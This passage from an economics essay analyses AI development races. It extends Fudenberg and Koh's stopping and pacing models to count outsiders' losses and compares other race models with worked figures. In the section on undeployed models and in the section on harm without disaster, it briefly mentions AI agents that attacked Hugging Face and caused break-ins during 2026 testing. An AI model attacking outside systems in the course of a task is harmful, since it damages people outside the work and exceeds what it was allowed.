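With the numbers above and an average delay of 2 units, a firm that stops while its rival keeps racing forever gets 0.74, which is 0.44 less than the 1.18 it would get from racing. Whether stopping is worth the risk of that loss depends on what the firm gains if its rival is rational. The firms might coordinate in two ways.

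- They might stop at the same moment. A firm could instead keep racing until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Against a rational rival, waiting is worth 5.45 rather than 10, a loss of 4.55. Stopping on time is better if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, or about 0.10.
- One firm might stop first and hope that the other follows. Against a rational rival, that is worth 3.24, which is 2.07 more than racing forever. It pays if the odds are at least 0.44/2.07, or about 0.21.

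As probabilities, these thresholds are about 9% and 17%. Below 9%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (0.21/odds)². If each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, the odds are 1 and the limit is about 4%.

Faster detection can make coordination harder. Suppose a firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, a probability of about 8%. With an average detection delay of 3 units, the firms can stop together. With a delay of 1 unit, they can't, because each loses little by waiting for confirmation and so prefers to wait. With a delay of half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since the other firm will follow quickly if it is rational. Fudenberg and Koh conclude in the August revision that faster detection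 alone need not solve the coordination problem.

That conclusion is correct, but with these numbers the effect appears only when firms think there is less than about a 12% chance that their rival is rational. The hazard is so high in this example that a little trust is enough to make firms stop. If it were lower, firms would lose less by racing and would need more trust to stop.

### When firms can pause and restart

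In their September 2026 paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from zero to one at every moment. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed v, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold.

This gives the firms a safe way to keep developing, which the firms in *Racing to Ruin* don't have. Both can advance at speed v, the rate at which safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing, and call developing at full speed racing. If one firm is ahead, pacing generally requires it to wait for the other to catch up, since a firm that is behind always races.

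Suppose both firms are level and on the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − v)(a − h), where h is the rival harm. Racing is worth more to both if this gain exceeds λ. Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If it slows to speed v, it gives up profit growth of (1 − v)a and avoids the hazard λ until the rival passes the threshold. It races if (1 − v)a exceeds λ. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − v)h.

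These cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions. With a = 0.5, h = 0.25 and v = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.125 and 0.25. The model needs a discount rate above a − h, so the table uses 0.3.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 5.7 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | Both |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.7 | Pacing only |

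The last column is limited to plans that depend on current capabilities and the current state of safety, not on how the firms got there. When the hazard grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

At a hazard of 0.2, the firms have a coordination problem. Both prefer that they both pace, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. Here an agreement to pace, or even a shared expectation that both will, could be enough to prevent a race.

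At a hazard of 0.1, the two firms would choose to race forever even if their chief executives trusted each other completely. Racing forever makes disaster certain eventually, after 10 units of time on average, but the firms still prefer it because of the profits they make before then. Competition isn't forcing them to race, so if pacing is the right choice for society here, it must be because of outsiders' losses.

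Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If v rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and pacing becomes an equilibrium even at a hazard of 0.1. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but it favours pacing when the hazard grows with the gap, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

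The firms also have to start early enough, because a pause above the safety threshold doesn't end the danger at once. At a hazard of 0.2, two level firms are willing to wait up to about 1.24 units of time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.62. If the gap is larger, they race forever, even though the same equilibrium plan would have kept them safe had they started with a smaller gap.

### Threats, and what firms can hide

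Firms that can restart can also threaten each other. Each firm can pace until the other stops pacing, then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − v)a, such threats can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing.

Threats can also support cooperation that is worse for the public. For some intermediate hazards and low enough discount rates, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing. The firms take turns at risky development above the safety threshold. Pacing carries no danger, so they earn the extra profit by accepting some chance of disaster. Evidence that AI companies are cooperating is therefore not enough to show that they are cooperating on safety.

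All of this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other's systems are. In practice, developers have internal models that nobody outside has seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead of (1 − v)L before its rival reacts. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, cheating is worth 8 − 4e^(−L/8), while pacing is worth 5.7. Pacing is sustainable only if the lag is at most about 4.5 units. At that lag, a cheating firm would be about 2.2 units of capability ahead when its rival reacted. Pacing is not sustainable at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it is an equilibrium at every lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Racing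 remains an equilibrium at every lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. This seems to be one of the model's more practical lessons, since it only requires rivals to learn of each other's progress sooner. The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is harder to accept. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. If internal models are dangerous too, a secret race puts the public at risk before the rival knows about it.

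In a footnote to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms took any social losses into account, "it would be easier to support pacing the frontier". They don't derive this, but it fits their model, because a firm with more to lose from disaster would need a larger gain to justify the same hazard. If the firm also counted outsiders' gains from faster progress, it could become more willing to accept that hazard.

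## How the stopping point moves when outsiders are counted

Fudenberg and Koh's profit-based model needs few changes to include outsiders. The derivation below extends it and appears in neither of their papers, and all the figures for outsiders are new calculations on the running example. These figures show how the stopping point depends on what outsiders have at stake, but they don't show where a real race should stop.

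As before, each firm's profit is e^(0.5 × own capability − 0.25 × rival's capability), the hazard is 0.05e^(0.4t) and the discount rate is 0.1. The two firms stay level and stop together, so at capability t they earn a combined 2e^(0.25t). If they count only profit, they race to a capability of 5.76 but would prefer a common cap of 4.02.

### Turning a one-off loss into a flow

Profits arrive over time, but a disaster may do its damage all at once, so we need to put both in the same form before we can add them.

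Suppose disaster strikes at date T and costs outsiders a lump sum L. Seen from the start, that costs Le^(−rT). Now suppose instead that outsiders receive a flow of rL until disaster strikes and nothing afterwards. That flow is worth

∫₀ᵀ rLe^(−rs) ds = L − Le^(−rT).

Counting a one-off loss of L when disaster strikes leads to the same decision as counting a flow of rL that disaster would end, where r is the discount rate, because the two totals differ only by L, whatever the firms do. At a discount rate of 0.1, a one-off loss of 20 is equivalent to losing a flow of 2 per unit of time, which is what the whole industry earns at the start.

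### The social stopping rule

Let F(t) be the total flow value at capability t, meaning the firms' profits plus everything outsiders would lose per unit of time if disaster struck. Someone choosing a common cap for society's benefit faces the same decision as the single firm did, with F in place of profit. Developing a little further raises F by F′ per unit of capability, and it risks losing all of F at the hazard rate λ. The social stopping point is therefore where

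F′(t) = λ(t)F(t), or equivalently F′(t)/F(t) = λ(t).

Society should stop when the proportional growth of total flow value falls to the hazard rate. The discount rate cancels out of this condition, as it did for the single firm.

If outsiders would lose a constant flow of 2, then F is 2e^(0.25t) + 2, and the rule becomes

0.25e^(0.25t)/(e^(0.25t) + 1) = 0.05e^(0.4t).

This simplifies to e^(0.4t) + e^(0.15t) = 5, which gives t ≈ 3.07. The constant doesn't grow, so it increases the loss from a disaster without increasing the gain from another step.

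The other cases in the table include a surplus of 2e^(0.6t), which represents benefits to outsiders that grow with capability and would end in a disaster. The surplus starts at 2 and grows more than twice as fast as industry profit.

| What outsiders would lose per unit of time | Social stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.02 | 39% |
| 2 | 3.07 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |
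| 2e^(0.6t) | 6.05 | 72% |
| 20 + 2e^(0.6t) | 5.19 | 58% |

With a constant stake of 20, total flow value initially grows at a rate of only 0.5/22, or about 0.023. This is below the initial hazard of 0.05, so development shouldn't begin. The same is true for any constant stake above 8, which is four times the industry's initial profit.

When only the surplus is counted, society should go further than the race does. The 72% chance of disaster is less reckless than it looks because outsiders in that case have nothing at stake except benefits that AI itself provides. By 6.05, those benefits have grown to about 38 times their starting value.

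### What it costs to stop in the wrong place

The next table shows how much the stopping point affects the total value to firms and outsiders at the start of the race, with one-off losses counted as flows.

| What outsiders would lose | Stop at the start | Firms' common cap (4.02) | Race (5.76) | Social stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 45 | 38 | 46 |
| 20 | 220 | 169 | 131 | 220 |
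| 2e^(0.6t) | 40 | 142 | 182 | 183 |
| 20 + 2e^(0.6t) | 240 | 280 | 285 | 288 |

When outsiders would lose 2, the race is worse for firms and outsiders combined than not developing at all, even though each firm would rather race than stop at the start. The firms' common cap would be nearly ideal, although they would choose it only to protect their profits.

With the surplus alone, the same agreement would cut total value from 182 to 142. The firms would gain a little by stopping early, but outsiders would lose far more. An agreement that makes a race safer can therefore still leave the public worse off.

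### Why the bias can go either way

Let P be industry profit and B the flow outsiders would lose. At the race's stopping point, the hazard is 0.5 and industry profit is growing at only 0.25. Society should go further than the race only if

B′ > 0.5B + 0.25P.

The left side is what outsiders gain from another step. It has to cover both the risk to everything they already have, 0.5B, and the firms' joint loss from the step, 0.25P. At 5.76, industry profit P is about 8.4, so the firms' joint loss is about 2.1.

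With the surplus alone, B is about 63.2 and grows by 37.9 per unit of capability, more than the 33.7 required, so the race stops too early. Adding the constant stake of 20 leaves the growth at 37.9 but raises the requirement to 43.7, so the race goes too far. The switch from stopping too early to going too far happens when the constant stake reaches about 8.4.

How fast the benefits grow matters as much as their size. If the surplus were 2e^(0.4t), the social stopping point would be 4.87, later than the firms' common cap but earlier than the stopping point in the race. In this example, no surplus, however large, can justify going beyond 5.76 if it grows at 0.5 or less, because the hazard there is already 0.5.

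Outsiders gain partly from the competition itself, because rivals harm each other partly by cutting prices, which helps customers. If customers start with no surplus, gain exactly what each firm's progress takes from its rival, and would lose those gains in a disaster, the social stopping point is 4.47. The firms' preferred cap is too low in this case because the firms count every price cut as a loss.

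### Which gains and losses belong in the total

In all these cases, disaster would end the benefits that AI provides. If it instead only bankrupted the industry, and outsiders kept the gains they already had, such as cures that AI had helped to find, those gains would still be a reason to continue but wouldn't be at risk. With a surplus of 2e^(0.6t) that survives disaster, and nothing else at stake for outsiders, the stopping point is about 50, by which time disaster is practically certain. Society would in effect accept the industry's collapse in exchange for faster discoveries.

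The reverse applies if AI becomes more destructive as it advances. A more capable system might cause a deadlier pandemic, which raises the loss from disaster without giving anyone a benefit beforehand. Suppose disaster causes a one-off loss of 20e^(0.25t). This is equivalent to losing a flow of 2e^(0.25t) at each capability level, but its growth isn't a gain from development. The social stopping point is then 2.29. If outsiders instead enjoyed a benefit of 2e^(0.25t) that disaster would end, the stopping point would be 4.02.

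Development can also harm outsiders without any disaster, as the break-ins during testing in 2026 did. Suppose such harm costs them a flow of h while the firms are developing and ends when they stop. Another unit of development then costs outsiders h once, whereas the capability it adds is valuable for as long as disaster doesn't strike. Society should stop when

F′ = λF + rh.

If outsiders have nothing else at stake and h is 2, the stopping point falls from 4.02 to 3.58. A stake of 2 that disaster would end changes the stopping point more. The discount rate does matter for harm that ends when development ends, because an impatient society gives more weight to harm now than to lasting benefits later.

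The discount rate also matters when people estimate the loss from a disaster as a fixed sum. A loss of 20 is equivalent to a flow of 2 at a discount rate of 0.1, but to a flow of 1 at a rate of 0.05. Halving the rate while keeping the sum fixed therefore moves the stopping point from 3.07 to 3.56, so a more patient society would take more risk. If the loss is instead 2 per unit of time forever, its present value doubles when the rate halves, and the stopping point stays at 3.07. The effect of a new discount rate therefore depends on whether a lump-sum estimate represents a fixed sum or the present value of a continuing loss.

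### When extra wealth matters less and less

So far, every dollar of surplus has counted equally. But most economists assume that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. They often represent this with a number θ, called risk aversion. When θ is 0, every dollar counts the same. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is above 1, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

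*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that this number largely determines how much extinction risk a social planner should accept. In one case, consumption growth raises the hazard rate towards a fixed limit. If θ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If θ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and how much depends more on how fast AI makes the economy grow.

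The running example gives a similar result if outsiders' consumption grows at a rate of 0.6 and their well-being starts at 2, initially rising as fast as the surplus did.

- If θ is 0, well-being is 2e^(0.6t), and the social stopping point is 6.05 as before.
- If θ is 1, well-being is 2 + 1.2t, and the stopping point is 3.65.
- If θ is 2, well-being is 4 − 2e^(−0.6t), and the stopping point is 2.90.

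So the case for going further than the race depends on valuing people's later gains almost as highly as their first ones. That is easier to defend if AI mainly gives people extra years of life than if it mainly gives extra consumption to people who already have plenty.

### When the first step looks bad but a later one doesn't

A large constant stake and a fast-growing surplus can together violate the single-crossing condition, in which case looking one small step ahead gives the wrong answer about when to stop.

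Suppose outsiders would lose a constant 32 as well as the surplus of 2e^(0.6t). At the start, total flow value grows at a rate of 0.047, below the hazard of 0.05, so under the rule, development should not begin. But the surplus soon becomes a larger part of the total, and the growth rate rises above the hazard at a capability of a little over 1. It falls below the hazard again at 3.87. Stopping at the start is worth 360, while continuing to 3.87 is worth about 362.

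The difference is tiny here, and once the constant stake reaches 35, development is never worthwhile. But development shouldn't necessarily stop just because the next AI model isn't worth its risk. If later models would bring much larger benefits, the decision requires comparing the risks and benefits of the whole path. That comparison can also count against development, since the later benefits arrive only if nothing goes wrong first.

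### When each firm counts the loss itself

The social stopping point assumes that someone can set a common cap. Without a cap, each firm might still count outsiders' losses as its own, because its leaders care about outsiders or because the law makes it pay for those losses.

Suppose outsiders would lose a constant flow of 2 in total, and each firm treats the whole loss as its own. A firm at capability x with a rival at y now acts as if its flow profit were

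e^(0.5x − 0.25y) + 2.

When the firms are level, a firm's proportional gain from advancing alone is 0.5e^(0.25t)/(e^(0.25t) + 2). This gain equals the hazard at about t = 4.51, compared with t = 5.76 when each firm counts only its own profit.

That is a large improvement, but 4.51 is still well above the social stopping point of 3.07. Each firm now counts the harm to outsiders but still ignores the harm to its rival. To stop at 3.07 without an agreement, each would have to count a loss of about 4.2, roughly twice the real one. If the firms counted 2 each and then agreed on a common cap, they would stop too early, at 2.06, because together they would count the same loss twice.

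A firm behaves quite differently once its rival has dropped out. It would go on to about 5.45 if the rival stopped at the start, and to about 5.21 if the rival stopped at 2.

A firm without a close rival earns more, so a fixed loss to outsiders is a smaller share of the total at stake. At 4.51, a firm that is level with its rival earns about 3.1, and the outsiders' loss of 2 is 39% of the total. At 5.45, a firm whose rival never started earns about 15.2, and the same loss is 12% of the total.

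### Why the published ceiling needs a new proof

Fudenberg and Koh prove their ceiling by assuming log-supermodularity, which means that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress. In the running example, that gain was 0.5 wherever the rival was. With p for the firm's own profit and c for the constant loss it counts, the gain becomes

0.5p/(p + c).

A rival's progress lowers p, which lowers this fraction whenever c is positive. Adding even a small constant therefore breaks the assumption.

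The published formulas then put the floor above the ceiling, so at least one of them must be wrong. The ceiling formula, which assumes the firms are level, gives 4.51. The floor formula, which assumes a rival is still at the start, gives 5.45.

In this example, a different argument still establishes the ceiling, provided each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Suppose a firm is thinking of stopping before 4.51 while its rival continues.

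1. If it stops, its rival will go past 4.51, because the rival now has a weaker competitor.
2. If it waits until 4.51 and then stops, it will have a better product, and its rival will stop at once. The frontier will also be lower than if it had stopped early.
3. If the rival stops first in the meantime, the waiting firm is better off still.

So neither firm stops before 4.51. Once they reach it together, either can stop and rely on the other to follow. Both firms stop at 4.51 in every equilibrium, which is below the level the published floor formula gives.

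Counting outsiders lowers the frontier less when only one firm is stopped, as might happen if a regulator can reach one developer but not the other. In the original example, halting one firm didn't change the frontier, because the remaining firm stopped at 5.76 anyway. When outsiders are counted, halting one firm at the start raises the frontier from 4.51 to 5.45 and the chance of disaster from 47% to 62%. The remaining firm still cares about outsiders, but it has much more profit to gain by going on.

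### Pacing when outsiders have something to lose

The same method applies to the case from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with a hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.3. Both firms preferred racing forever, worth 6.7 to each, to pacing, worth 5.7, but pacing can be better for society once outsiders' losses are counted.

Those losses needn't be large. A constant flow of C that a disaster would end is worth C/0.3 if the firms pace, since pacing carries no danger, and C/0.4 if they race. Pacing reduces total industry value by about 1.9, so it is better for society than racing forever if C is above about 2.3, only slightly more than the industry's initial profit of 2. If each firm counted the loss as its own, a C of about 1.1 would be enough for it to prefer that both pace.

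But this comparison is between pacing forever and racing forever, and profits grow under both. Eventually, a fixed stake of 2.3 would be small next to those profits, and racing would look better again. Permanent pacing would be justified only if outsiders' stake grew at least as fast as the industry's.

Outsiders' gains can also favour racing. Racing raises capability half a unit per unit of time faster than pacing does. If disaster would end a surplus that grows at more than 0.2 per unit of capability, outsiders gain more from the faster growth than they lose from the hazard of 0.1, so counting the public's interests makes pacing harder to justify.

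### If the danger remains after development stops

Except with pacing, we have assumed so far that the danger ends when the firms stop. If the danger is instead a state risk, it continues after development ends, and a total flow value of F is then worth F/(r + λ), just as a single firm's profit was worth π/(r + λ).

Another small step raises F, but it also raises the hazard permanently. It is worth taking as long as F/(r + λ) is still growing, so society should stop when

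F′/F = λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is how much the hazard rises per unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh derive the corresponding condition for a firm, with the growth of its own profit on the left. Under this rule, a hazard that is severe but no longer rising gives nobody a reason to stop.

In the running example, the right side is 0.4λ/(0.1 + λ). This is always below 0.4, so both firms race until disaster, as the single firm would. The social stopping points also change.

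| What outsiders would lose | Danger ends when firms stop | Danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.02 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2e^(0.6t) | 6.05 | Never stops |
| 20 + 2e^(0.6t) | 5.19 | 0 |

When outsiders have little to gain, state risk is a reason to stop earlier, because each step leaves a permanent danger. A constant stake of only 1.75 is then enough to rule out starting. If only the surplus is counted, benefits always grow faster than the danger erodes their value, so development continues until disaster.

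In the last row, growth is too slow at first to justify the risk but fast enough later, so the only sensible choices are never to begin or never to stop. Never beginning is worth 160, and continuing until disaster is worth about 150. A slightly larger surplus could reverse the answer, so a planner would want very good estimates before relying on the model here.

### Nothing left to lose

Under a state risk, more danger can be a reason to continue. Suppose the world faces a permanent extra hazard of 0.1 at every capability level. Each step still adds the same amount of danger, but everyone's future is less likely to arrive, so there is less to protect. If only profits count, the best common cap rises from 3.01 to 4.74. Under a transition risk, the same addition would lower the cap from 4.02 to 2.75, because stopping would remove the extra hazard too.

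Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. The effect depends on the extra danger being the same at every level. If the hazard instead doubled at every level, each step would also add twice as much danger, and the best common cap would fall from 3.01 to 1.28.

Counting outsiders weakens the effect of the extra hazard on the stopping point but doesn't remove it. With a constant stake of 2, the extra hazard of 0.1 moves the social stopping point from 0 to 2.54, because it also makes outsiders' future less certain and so leaves them less to lose from another step. With a stake of 20, society shouldn't start even with the extra hazard.

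This assumes that firms and outsiders face the same background danger. A developer close to bankruptcy may have little to lose, because its likely failure makes its future profits worth less. That gives it a stronger reason to gamble on a riskier system. A planner would not share this reason, because the public has a great deal to lose and its future doesn't depend on whether the company survives.

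A lower social discount rate has the opposite effect, because it gives more weight to the distant years in which a permanent hazard would still be present. If only profits count, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the best common cap from 3.01 to 1.28, and at rates of 0.03 or below, development shouldn't begin. The discount rate therefore matters a great deal under state risk, although it made no difference to the basic rule for transition risk.

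The discount rate and a constant extra hazard enter the rule only as a sum, so background danger limits how far patience can move the stopping point. With an extra hazard of 0.1, even a society that doesn't discount the future would stop at 3.01, the same point as a society with a discount rate of 0.1 and no extra hazard. The effect of discounting can also differ between models. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls a higher rate of time preference "a double-edged sword" when risk aversion is around or below 1.

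Real AI systems probably carry both kinds of danger, and safety research may reduce both over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that half of the hazard at full speed comes from capable models in use and half from training stronger ones. In its calibration, slower development helps because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. If it didn't, going slowly would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even laboratories acting together wouldn't slow down. The value of delay to outsiders therefore depends on what safety researchers achieve during it, and none of the stopping points above reflect that progress.

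## What other race models count and leave out

Other models of AI races also mostly leave out outsiders, but they differ in which competitors a disaster harms. In some, only the careless developer loses anything, while in others every competitor does, including the careful ones. This assumption largely determines whether a race would slow if the disaster were worse or if developers began to count outsiders' losses.

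### Is a disaster worse than losing?

The 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman includes a term called enmity, e, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adopts for its own version. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, while a disaster leaves every firm with 0. If e is 0, the firm doesn't mind who wins, but if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the firm doesn't care whether its rival's system is safe.

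Suppose two firms are equally likely to win, and the winner's AI is safe with probability s. A firm with enmity e has an expected payoff of s/2 + (1 − e)s/2. An outsider who gains 1 from safe AI, whoever builds it, has an expected payoff of s. A firm with no enmity has the same expected payoff as the outsider, so enmity measures one way in which a firm's interests differ from the public's.

The size of the disaster also affects enmity. Suppose a firm would get 100 from winning, 20 from losing and 0 after a disaster. Losing then gives it 20% of what winning does, so its enmity is 0.8. If the firm would instead suffer a loss of 900 in a disaster, losing the race would be almost as good as winning compared with that outcome, and its enmity would be only 0.08. But if the public bore that 900 loss, the firm's enmity would stay at 0.8.

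*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes later work by Trager and colleagues in which each competitor divides its resources between performance and safety. More performance raises a competitor's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues add that a competitor may put too much into performance if it overestimates its rival.

The winner of such a race keeps the benefit, but the risk may be spread widely. For example, suppose that shifting money from safety to performance would raise a state's expected winnings by 10 and cause expected losses of 100. If 50 countries, including that state, shared the losses equally, the state would bear only 2, so it would make the shift.

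### When only the careless developer pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that unsafe work mainly harms the developer who does it. Developers advance through a series of rounds, and each can work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster and avoids the cost of safety measures, but it may lead to a setback that wipes out all the developer's earnings.

Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way. For every 1 that safe developers earn per unit of time, unsafe developers earn 1.5 if they avoid a setback. If the chance of a setback is p, unsafe developers earn 1.5(1 − p) on average, which is more than 1 if p is below a third. In general, developers as a group earn more on average by working unsafely if p is below 1 − 1/s, where s is the relative speed of unsafe work.

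Individual developers go on taking risks well beyond that point. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Safe strategies win out only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78% in this case. This gives three zones:

- Below 33%, unsafe work is best for the developers as a group and is also what they choose.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by working safely, but they work unsafely.
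- Above 78%, they work safely without any regulation.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would improve social welfare in the middle zone and could reduce it in the lowest one. For some very long races, they even recommend encouraging risk-taking. But they define social welfare as the developers' average payoff. They report that the zones stay the same if the race's participants share the setbacks, but that version also leaves out harm to people outside the race.

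Counting harm to outsiders, which this model leaves out, would move the lower boundary. Suppose a setback also costs the public ten times what a safe developer would have earned over the same period. Unsafe work is then better overall only if 1.5(1 − p) − 10p is more than 1, which requires p to be below about 4%. Regulation would then help in most of the zone where it looked harmful.

Outsiders' gains could move the boundary the other way. If customers gain as much as developers earn, and keep those gains after a setback, the boundary rises from 33% to 67%. If they lose those gains in a setback, the boundary stays at 33%, because both sides of the comparison double.

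Recent experiments with this type of game define loss even more narrowly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play companies in such a race. Only the winner, or those tied for first, can suffer a setback. A company that falls behind keeps its earlier earnings, however many risks it took.

Under the experiment's payoffs, two companies that always work safely can expect 59 each. Two that never do can expect about 61 each if the setback risk is 10%, and about 27 if it is 60%. These figures don't depend on how much a setback would harm the public. So a high rate of unsafe choices in this experiment shows how players gamble with their own payoffs, and we can infer little from it about how they would treat a danger to other people.

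### When one mistake hurts every competitor

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a disaster that no competitor can escape. Each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe in which every competitor loses 1. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions, much as it depends only on the leader's capability in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A competitor that is careful alone therefore becomes less likely to win without reducing the danger.

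As a result, everyone chooses the same level of restriction in equilibrium, and the competitor that cares most about winning determines which levels can last. A level can last only if

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε.

Here N is the number of competitors, π is the value of the prize to the competitor who wants it most, and α measures how decisive a technological lead is. On the right, ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when someone loosens the restrictions by 1%.

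Suppose there are two competitors, the prize is worth a tenth of each competitor's loss from a catastrophe, and α is 1. The left side is then about 0.024, so the competitors can't settle on any level where loosening the restrictions by 1% would reduce the chance of survival by less than 0.024%. If α were 10, the figure would be 0.24%.

The competitors as a group gain nothing from this danger, because loosening restrictions together wouldn't enlarge the fixed prize. If they could agree on one level of restriction, they would accept no risk. Outsiders might disagree if they stood to gain from a more powerful technology, but the model doesn't include such gains.

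We can add outsiders' losses to the formula. If each competitor also counted losses to the public nine times as large as its own, a catastrophe would seem ten times as bad, which has the same effect as a prize a tenth as valuable. The left side would fall from 0.024 to about 0.0025, so the competitors could settle at a much safer level. But a contest ten times as decisive would cancel that improvement. Polborn shows that a decisive enough contest leads to maximum recklessness no matter how small the prize is.

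### When a worse disaster doesn't slow the race

In the models so far, a competitor that fears a disaster more is more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that greater fear may not make a competitor more careful at all. In its model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy it takes the whole prize, but if the AGI is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss.

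Suppose deploying an AGI lowers a state's payoff by 9, the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 100. If a safe AGI is worth 15 to the state that deploys it, that state expects to gain 13.5, lose 10 from a possible disaster and lose 9 from deployment, for a total of −5.5. The other state gains nothing and still expects to lose 10. Each state would therefore rather be first, even though being first has a negative expected value.

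If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the two payoffs become −95.5 and −100. The advantage of being first is still 4.5, because the risk of disaster lowers both payoffs by the same amount.

| Smallest value of a safe AGI at which... | Disaster costs each state 100 | Disaster costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| each state would rather deploy than let its rival deploy | 10 | 10 |
| the state that deploys expects to gain | 21 | 121 |
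| the two states together expect to gain | 32 | 232 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows with the size of the disaster. (The formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the proof makes the intended meaning clear.)

This reasoning assumes that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will. If both waited, neither would suffer the expected loss. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a stable agreement to develop AGI safely is possible once the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first. That model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way and that each state expects the other to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see each other stop, and each knows that its rival will also want to stop once the danger is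 high enough. So the prospect of a worse disaster can still deter a competitor that believes its restraint will change what its rival does.

Tan's social planner adds up only the two states' payoffs. If a disaster costs each state 100 and the rest of the world 800, the threshold for society rises from 32 to 121. If the rest of the world instead loses nothing and gains as much as the winner from a safe AGI, the threshold falls to 16. With both effects, the threshold is 61.

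Even if each state came to care about the rest of the world, this race wouldn't slow. Each would then count a loss of 900 in a disaster, whoever caused it. That loss would lower both payoffs equally, so the states would still deploy at 10. To slow the race, the loss would have to fall more heavily on whichever state deployed the AGI, which is why Tan turns to liability.

Concern for outsiders can even make the race faster. Tan also considers a state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts the chances of safety at 90% and 88%, and it would lose 100 in a disaster, its threshold falls from 10 to about 8. If it also counts the 800 that others would lose, it would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it to prevent its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one. This would be reasonable if the state were right about the difference, but both states might believe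 that their own AGI was safer.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect when the industry is large. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms until the market exceeds a critical size, after which the expected value is negative but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

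In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk when the number of competitors is above the critical size. With fewer competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk.

### Whose welfare counts as "social"?

These models often use the words "social" or "welfare" for a total that includes only the competitors.

| Model | Who loses in a disaster | Outsiders counted? | Standard of comparison |
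|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as adapted in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* | Every firm gets 0 | No | Chance of disaster |
| Han and colleagues, main model | The unsafe developer loses its earnings | No | Average payoff of the developers |
| Polborn | Every competitor loses 1 | No | What a single developer would choose |
| Tan | Both competitors lose the same amount | No | Combined payoff of the two competitors |
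| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Every laboratory loses its future business | No | Best common rule for the laboratories |

Tan's competitors are states, so their losses may at least partly include those of their own citizens.

### What a month of delay is worth

The last model in the table can also quantify delay. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much faster three competing laboratories would go than under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field.

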